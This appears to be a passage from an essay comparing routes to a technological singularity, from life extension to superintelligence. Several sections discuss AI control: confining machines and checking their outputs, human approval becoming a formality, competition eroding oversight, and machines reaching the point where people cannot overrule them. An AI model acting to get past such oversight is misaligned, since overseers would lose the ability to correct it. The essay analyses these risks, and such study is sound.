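Tsuruta notes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that most philosophers who discuss immortality hold that an immortal life would not be a human life, because human lives are finite by nature. Tsuruta disagrees and concludes that immortality could be desirable. But the majority's argument would not apply to people who only stopped aging, because their lives would still be finite. They would die of something else, usually within a few thousand years.

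Kass makes the strongest claim of this kind, writing that the new immortals "would not be like us at all". He thinks mortality gives people four things:

- **Engagement.** Professional tennis players would not enjoy their lives 25% more if they played 25% more games.
- **Seriousness.** Homer's gods live forever and are frivolous, whereas people who know their time is short try to do something worthwhile with it.
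- **Beauty and love.** People may treasure what is beautiful because neither it nor they will last.
- **Virtue.** Only someone who can die is able to give their life for something.

The last of these doesn't apply to indefinite life extension, since a person who had stopped ageing could still die rescuing someone and would be giving up far more. The first would also count against the decades that medicine has already added to people's lives, which few people regret. Kass's point about seriousness is harder to dismiss, because many people work better with a deadline. He admits exceptions, including the desire to understand things and the best friendships, but thinks they are rare. Much of his argument fails if they are common.

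Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* asks why a technology that lets people be human for longer should threaten their humanity. Kass would answer that choosing immortality means choosing to become someone else. That might be true of a being who could never die, but he gives little reason to think it would be true of a healthy 150-year-old.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that a mind which stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To live indefinitely, the mind would have to grow. Once it had grown enough, he wondered, what fellow-feeling could it have with the person it had once been? This is close to Williams's dilemma, but Vinge was worried about capacity rather than character, and his way out requires a superhuman mind.

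A limited mind need not repeat itself as long as the world keeps changing. Someone with an ordinary memory could forget most of their early centuries and go on meeting new people and ideas, much as people today forget most of their childhood. But a 2,000-year-old who remembered only the last century might have no more connection with their first life than with that of a distant ancestor. Vinge argues persuasively that nobody could remember everything without a larger mind. If people responded by enlarging their minds, the resulting break would come from greater-than-human intelligence, possibly thousands of years after medicine had ended ageing.

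### The case against a break

Every human society has had to plan for its members growing old and for children taking their place. Ending ageing would remove that need, so it would pass the loose version of the test for a new subject of history, as farming did. The objections are to stronger claims about its significance.

One objection is that nobody would see the break happen. If no one had yet lived longer than the present record of 122 years when medicine reached escape velocity, the first 150th birthday would still be at least 28 years away, and the first 1,000th nearly nine centuries. Fight Aging!'s *The Methuselarity* points out that life expectancy is calculated from past deaths, so the effect of a medical advance might not appear in it for a decade or more. People could be sure they had passed the threshold only by looking back. That makes de Grey's "just like that" misleading about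 how the change would feel, but a slow start doesn't rule out a break, since farming was one and took millennia to spread.

A more serious objection is that the same kind of beings would go on making history. De Grey wants to preserve the human body, and told his 2009 audience that after the Methuselarity nobody would need to upload their mind to a computer, because "Squishy stuff will be fine." People aged 300 would have more experience than anyone alive today, and perhaps more money and power, but they would still think at human speed and quarrel about familiar things. Indefinite lives would therefore fail the strict test, which requires a new kind of actor, unless people also altered how their minds work.

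Longer lives would also do little to speed up other changes. If people who now work for 40 of their 80 years worked for nearly all of a much longer life, the share of the population at work could at most double. This large gain could happen only once, because a scientist who lives for 2,000 years does no more research each year than one who lives for 1,000. The model by Hughes and colleagues gives a smaller gain, with output per person about 30% higher than it would otherwise be. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, requires each improvement to help produce the next.

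De Grey still sees some feedback. In the Edge essay he argues that defeating ageing would encourage society to pursue other transformative technologies that only a few visionaries now take seriously. That is possible, but confidence is a weak kind of feedback, and careful people with centuries to lose might avoid new technologies with unknown risks. De Grey himself doesn't expect the acceleration to last. He predicts that once technology has dealt with people's remaining troubles, they will lose interest in developing it further, and progress will become fitful and slow. People would then live indefinitely in a world that changed less from century to century than it does now.

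## Whether superintelligence is a different kind of break

De Grey forecasts that people will live indefinitely while technological progress slows, which resembles what Vinge expected if nobody ever created a superhuman mind. Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", which sets superintelligence apart from every other route. If he is right, cures for ageing, robot factories and very fast growth could all happen without a singularity in his sense.

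### Riches without superhuman minds

Vinge considered what people would see if the singularity was never going to happen. One possibility was that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, which would make a brain as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

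Vinge thought that people would probably regard this as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress. He compared it to the future that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Vinge noted that even Stent accepted that developing transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his predictions.

Stent's exception implies that superhuman minds would be enough for progress to continue. Vinge also needs to show that progress would stop without them, which is harder to defend. Hardware did not level off on his schedule, and the obstacle he describes is a shortage of design ability, which a very large number of ordinary minds might also overcome. A company that could run ten million copies of a competent engineer could work through designs that would overwhelm a staff of ten thousand, although no copy would be cleverer than a person.

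His complaint that the world would never properly absorb its riches has the same weakness. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 useful treatments a year and a doctor has time to learn about 50. Many patients will miss the treatment that would have helped them. But software that matches patients to treatments could fix this without being superhuman at anything else. So if superhumanity is the essence of a singularity, the reason must be something other than continued progress.

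### Who would make history

Vinge's better reason is that if machines come to outthink people in practically every field, they may make the plans that matter most. Plagues and droughts have also shaped history, but until now only people have made plans to shape it.

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) illustrates the danger with his pet rabbit, which accidentally bit his finger. He needed only ointment and a plaster, but he points out that if the rabbit had been a tiger, he would be dead. People's safety can depend on what a powerful creature does even if it isn't hostile. Smith thinks the arrival of AI means humanity's destiny is now mostly outside its control.

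Vinge expected superhuman minds to differ from people in more than ability. They could communicate much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought the new era would be too different to fit ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that can share only a little information at a time.

Law and politics make the same assumption. If one copy of a negotiator promises to repay a loan, then merges with three copies that promised nothing, no court has a settled way to decide who owes the money. An election would make little sense if one voter could temporarily become a thousand. A 300-year-old or a very rich person would cause neither problem.

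The best reply is that institutions can keep machines as tools, however capable the machines become. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people went on making the decisions. Narayanan added in September 2026 that people don't need to take part in every task, as long as they can oversee the overall process at enough points.

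Drexler had proposed a similar plan for superhuman machines. As Vinge describes it, people would confine the machines physically or build rules into them, then examine their results before using them. Checking results this way should work well for a mathematical proof, which a computer can check line by line, but much less well for foreign policy advice, which nobody can test without following it.

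An article from the University of Sydney argues that today's AI agents have no goals of their own and do nothing unless people give them one. But a goal leaves most decisions to whoever pursues it. A general ordered to win a war still decides which cities to attack, and may choose some that his government never would have.

Formal control can also outlast real control. A minister who had to approve 1,000 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each, which is too little time to do more than sign. Britain's monarch still formally approves every law that Parliament passes but doesn't decide what the law will be. Narayanan's oversight points help only if the people working at them have the time, knowledge and power to say no.

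Competition makes it hard to keep people in charge of approving what machines do. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. A company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Institutions could prevent this if rivals accepted the same rules, but getting them to do so is harder than supervising one machine.

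Narayanan concedes that the balance could break with "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI builds better AI without people in the loop. This puts him closer to Vinge than his description of AI as "normal" might imply. He considers regulating that closed loop more important than regulating how much computing power a company uses.

Building a superintelligence would not by itself determine whether people or machines make the decisions that shape history. A government could keep one as an adviser and overrule it, while a careless army could hand decisions to machines much less clever than people. But the better a machine's judgement is, the more people lose by ignoring it. Superintelligence would therefore put more pressure on people to hand over decisions than longer lives or faster growth would.

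### Whether the other breaks would follow

A second argument for treating superintelligence as different is that it would probably cause the other breaks, while none of them would reliably cause it. Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress into years or months. It suggests the results could include much longer healthy lives and enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy.

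A cure for ageing would do little to bring about superintelligence, because it would give AI researchers longer careers but not the knowledge to build a better mind. Robot factories could help much more if a shortage of computing power is holding AI research back, because they could produce enormous numbers of chips. Emulated researchers could also work on AI at high speed. But robots that can run factories alone would already need capable AI, so it may be hard to say which break caused the other.

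The case that superintelligence would speed up everything else rests on a calculation by Forethought. In the standard economic model it uses, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, partly because they duplicate one another's work. Speeding up progress tenfold therefore takes about 21.5 times as much research effort at the start. Because ideas also get harder to find, research effort must then grow by 40% a year, instead of the usual 4%, to keep up that pace. After ten years, research effort has to reach 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times its original level.

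| Research effort | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, on past trends | 4% | 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | about 100% | 600 times or more |
| AI, in Forethought's conservative scenario | fivefold | about 10 million times |
| AI, on the trends of early 2025 | 25-fold | about 100 trillion times |

The AI figures start when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers. In the conservative scenario, training runs can't get larger and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop in its own software. The model still gives more than 300 years' worth of progress in ten years, which is why Forethought considers "a century in a decade" a cautious forecast.

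The apparently enormous margin depends on being able to use so many researchers. Some experiments have to follow one another, and once every useful parallel task has a researcher, any extra researchers have to wait. In a footnote, Forethought tries a formula in which each doubling of research effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Forethought concedes that the case is no longer clear under this assumption.

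It answers that overall progress is an average, so advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of progress in medicine and high-energy physics. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has produced more than 200 million predictions, which in some ways would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years.

This answer preserves the forecast of a century of progress in a decade but weakens the claim that superintelligence would bring the other breaks. Suppose ten fields count equally, and five advance 20 times as fast as before while the other five stop. The average pace is still ten times the old one. If ageing research is among the fields that stop, people could get a century of progress without living any longer. It is a likely candidate because many of its experiments have to wait for animals or people to grow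 old.

Institutions also add delays. During the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, the world would change as much during a 15-day notice period as it now does in five months.

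Such delays can protect people, but can also leave them too little time to think. Forethought imagines all the changes since 1925 happening within ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. Leaders in that position would have a strong reason to let machines decide, so a faster pace would make it harder for people to remain the main makers of history.

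Economic growth could lag even further behind. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. The table compares their baseline with rates that people in the AI industry have suggested for advanced economies, and shows the effect of each over 15 years.

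| Growth per year | Suggested by | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Long-run average for total US output | 1.6 times |
| 4% to 5% | Moll and Imas | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| 10% to 15% | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 4.2 to 8.1 times |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness* | 51 times |
| 100% | Moll and Imas's reading of a post by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | 32,768 times |

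At 4.5% a year, an economy doubles in about 16 years, roughly as fast as the world economy did during the 20th century. Superintelligence could therefore exist for more than a decade without passing the growth test. Moll and Imas argue for a delay but make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they do not rule out a later jump.

Even if superintelligence led to all the other breaks, that would not make it unique. Every route to a singularity also depends on the Industrial Revolution, which led to computers, IVF and modern medicine. Superintelligence would differ because the machines themselves could discover the next technology and decide what to do with it. So the second argument is a good reason to think superintelligence is important, but the claim that it is a different kind of event depends mostly on the first.

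### Continuity and the smooth curve

Kurzweil regards machine intelligence as the next stage of a process that began with biological evolution, so he sees no separate event of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in his 2005 book that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. If people merge with machines, the machines do not replace them, and people continue to make history in an altered form.

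Vinge partly agrees, writing that the world after the singularity would fit a tradition of change and cooperation that may be older than life itself. But a continuous process can still produce something new. Apes evolved into humans without any child differing sharply from its parents, yet humans were a new kind of actor. Kurzweil's view is a good reason to doubt that the change would be sudden, but it doesn't show that the resulting beings would be the same kind of actor as humans.

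Altman makes a similar point in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of any exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every year, it always grows 1,024-fold over the next ten years, and its level ten years ago always looks tiny by comparison. Because no year on the curve is special, no point on it marks the moment of the singularity.

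Altman thinks people will adapt. They were amazed when AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon began to wonder when it could write a beautiful novel. He expects people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s, though he also expects that decade to be wildly different in other important ways. He suggests that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and that people today might say the same of jobs a thousand years from now.

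None of this shows that humans would still be the ones making history. Somebody who buys 1% of a company's shares every month can outvote everyone else from month 51 on, though that month's purchase is no bigger than the others. Machines could likewise improve smoothly and still reach the point where people can no longer overrule them, perhaps in a year when daily life hardly changes.

Altman also describes feedback loops that could make the curve much steeper. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and imagines the first million humanoid robots running an entire supply chain and building more robots. His gentle outcome depends on conditions that an exponential curve does not guarantee. He wants people first to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what they collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence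 cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one company or country.

### Slow effects

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt that there will be a distinct event. "Normal" here doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The guide describes a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. Benefits and risks appear when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it, so people, companies and governments have many chances to influence the result.

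If an AI system designs an excellent new drug, a company still has to make and test it, a regulator has to approve it, doctors have to learn about it, and somebody has to pay for it. Each of those steps delays the drug's effect and gives people another chance to intervene.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could manage its risks by control alone, without alignment. The speed of adoption depends largely on who is adopting. A hospital may take years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use one in its own research on the day it is ready. The delay between building a system and using it is therefore shortest in AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

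Narayanan's answer for research is a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everybody uses similar models and their ideas become more alike. A hundred laboratories that follow their own hunches will explore more possibilities than a hundred that ask the same model what to try. But he thinks it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

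Narayanan (2026) also made an explicit exception to his position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July 2026. He called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different, and ended with a vision of humans and AI forming a "co-superintelligence". On this view, the framework is still a good guide to the economy before such a discontinuity, but it no longer rules one out.

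*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. The evidence from deployment so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor better than their critics, since US productivity growth still looks ordinary, though it would also look ordinary now if most of AI's effect came late.

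Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that forecasts of imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation each combine a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Somebody could accept that machines will eventually outthink people in every field and still expect this to take 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's causal chain is evidence about speed. Slow adoption doesn't settle whether superintelligence would be a new kind of actor, because that is a question about direction.

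### Whether an explosion is needed

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He has come to think that this may be the wrong way to frame the problem.

There is a good case for his suggestion. People would have to live with minds that outthink them whether machines far beyond human ability appeared after two months of runaway self-improvement or after 12 years of steady work by human engineers. Smith's own comparison of rabbit and tiger does not depend on how quickly the tiger grew. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach superintelligence, but the change in who makes history could happen without one.

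The speed would still affect who controlled the machines. If AI ability doubles every month, a developer with a three-month lead has systems eight times as capable as its nearest rival's. If ability doubles every year, the same lead makes its systems only about 19% more capable. A fast explosion could therefore give one company or government far more power than its rivals before they could respond, while slower progress would leave several rivals nearly level. Twelve years would also give legislators time to write rules, though they might not write any.

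### Clark's singularity

On 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, Jack Clark said, "The singularity is here." In the text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he uses "singularity" to mean an AI-driven speed-up of all science that people struggle to follow, which does not require a superintelligence. Among Sandberg's nine meanings, this is closest to "accelerating change", though it also includes part of his "prediction horizon" meaning.

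Clark quotes Vinge to support his definition, but the quoted sentence begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Vinge saw the creation of superhuman minds as the cause and faster progress as a consequence of the singularity, whereas Clark defines the singularity as the faster progress itself. A million ordinary AI researchers could therefore bring about a singularity in Clark's sense if they worked cheaply enough, but not in Vinge's.

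His evidence is strongest in mathematics, where AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Smith quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying this took 88 hours. In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, and AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely. Clark finds it especially significant that one underlying model can do most of these things. An improvement to a general model may help in both mathematics and chemistry, whereas a human mathematician who learns to prove better theorems doesn't become a better chemist.

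These examples show what AI can do at the frontier of several sciences, but they don't measure the pace of science as a whole. Clark offers a way to test that. He notes that for about half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while getting less from each. If the singularity has begun in his sense, that trend should reverse in many fields, including some with slow experiments. He expects the wider speed-up "in the coming years".

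So even if Clark's claim turns out to be true, Vinge's singularity may not have begun. AI already surpasses people at some kinds of mathematics, so greater-than-human ability drives progress there. But people still choose most of the problems and decide what to do with the answers. Vinge's singularity would require machines that surpass people far more generally.

### The routes compared

The table applies the three tests for a break to each route and shows whether the change would reinforce itself. "Strict" means a new kind of actor, and "loose" means the same actors live under new basic conditions. Each score assumes the route succeeds, though several routes are unlikely to succeed soon.

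| Route | Jump in growth | Loss of predictability | Change of subject | Feeds on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines | Disputed: large, but perhaps late | Large, though not total | Disputed: strict if machines come to decide | Disputed: possibly strongly |
| Brain emulation | Large if copies are cheap | Large | Disputed: loose or strict | Potentially strongly |
| Networks of people and computers | None so far | Some | Doubtful | Weakly |
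| Brain implants | Little without AI | Little without AI | Loose at most without AI | Very little without AI |
| Embryo selection | Small and slow | Little for decades | Disputed: loose or strict | Slowly |
| Accelerating growth from new ideas | Large | Large | Loose | Disputed: depends on the last human tasks |
| Self-reproducing industry | Large | Disputed: perhaps modest | Loose | Strongly, up to physical limits |
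| Indefinite life extension | Small | Disputed: could go either way | Loose | Weakly |

Three of the cells for superintelligence are disputed. On growth, Moll and Imas expect AI to speed it up considerably over the next 10 to 15 years but not to push it above 10% a year, whereas Forethought's argument implies a much larger effect once machines and factories catch up with the new ideas. The subject cell depends on whether people keep the power to overrule AI. On self-reinforcement, Eth and Davidson describe a feedback loop that could accelerate through software improvements alone, while Naam thinks the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Existing data are consistent with either view.

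Brain emulation is hard to classify because an emulated engineer would remember a human childhood and have human motives. If emulations lived as separate individuals, they would still be the same kind of actor, though in very strange conditions, which fits the loose version. If they began to copy and merge their memories, as Vinge expected of superhuman minds, the strict version would fit better. The same technology could therefore fit either version, depending on how the emulations chose to live or what their owners did with them.

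It is unclear whether embryo selection would raise intelligence enough to produce a new kind of actor. Choosing the best of ten embryos would produce people well within the existing range of ability. Many rounds of selection might produce people far outside it, although they would still have bodies and need decades to grow up. The table provides no way to determine how large a difference in intelligence would be enough, and neither Vinge nor Simon provides one.

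The growth routes would affect forecasts differently. An economy that doubles every year by building more of the same robots and factories could be easier to forecast than one that depends on inventions nobody has made yet, because its owners would know roughly how much steel and electricity they needed next year. The political effects of such a robot economy would be much harder to foresee, particularly if governments no longer needed their people as workers and soldiers. For growth from new ideas, the feedback becomes strong only when machines take over nearly all the tasks that now limit output, and Jones and his critics disagree about how soon that will happen.

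Indefinite life extension scores well below superintelligent machines. De Grey ranks them the other way around, but he judges a change by how it would feel, which the table doesn't measure. Life extension is also the only route that might make the future easier to predict. If the same people ran governments and companies for centuries, others would come to know their habits very well. But long lives could also have effects that nobody has seen, since no society has had members who remembered events from 500 years earlier.
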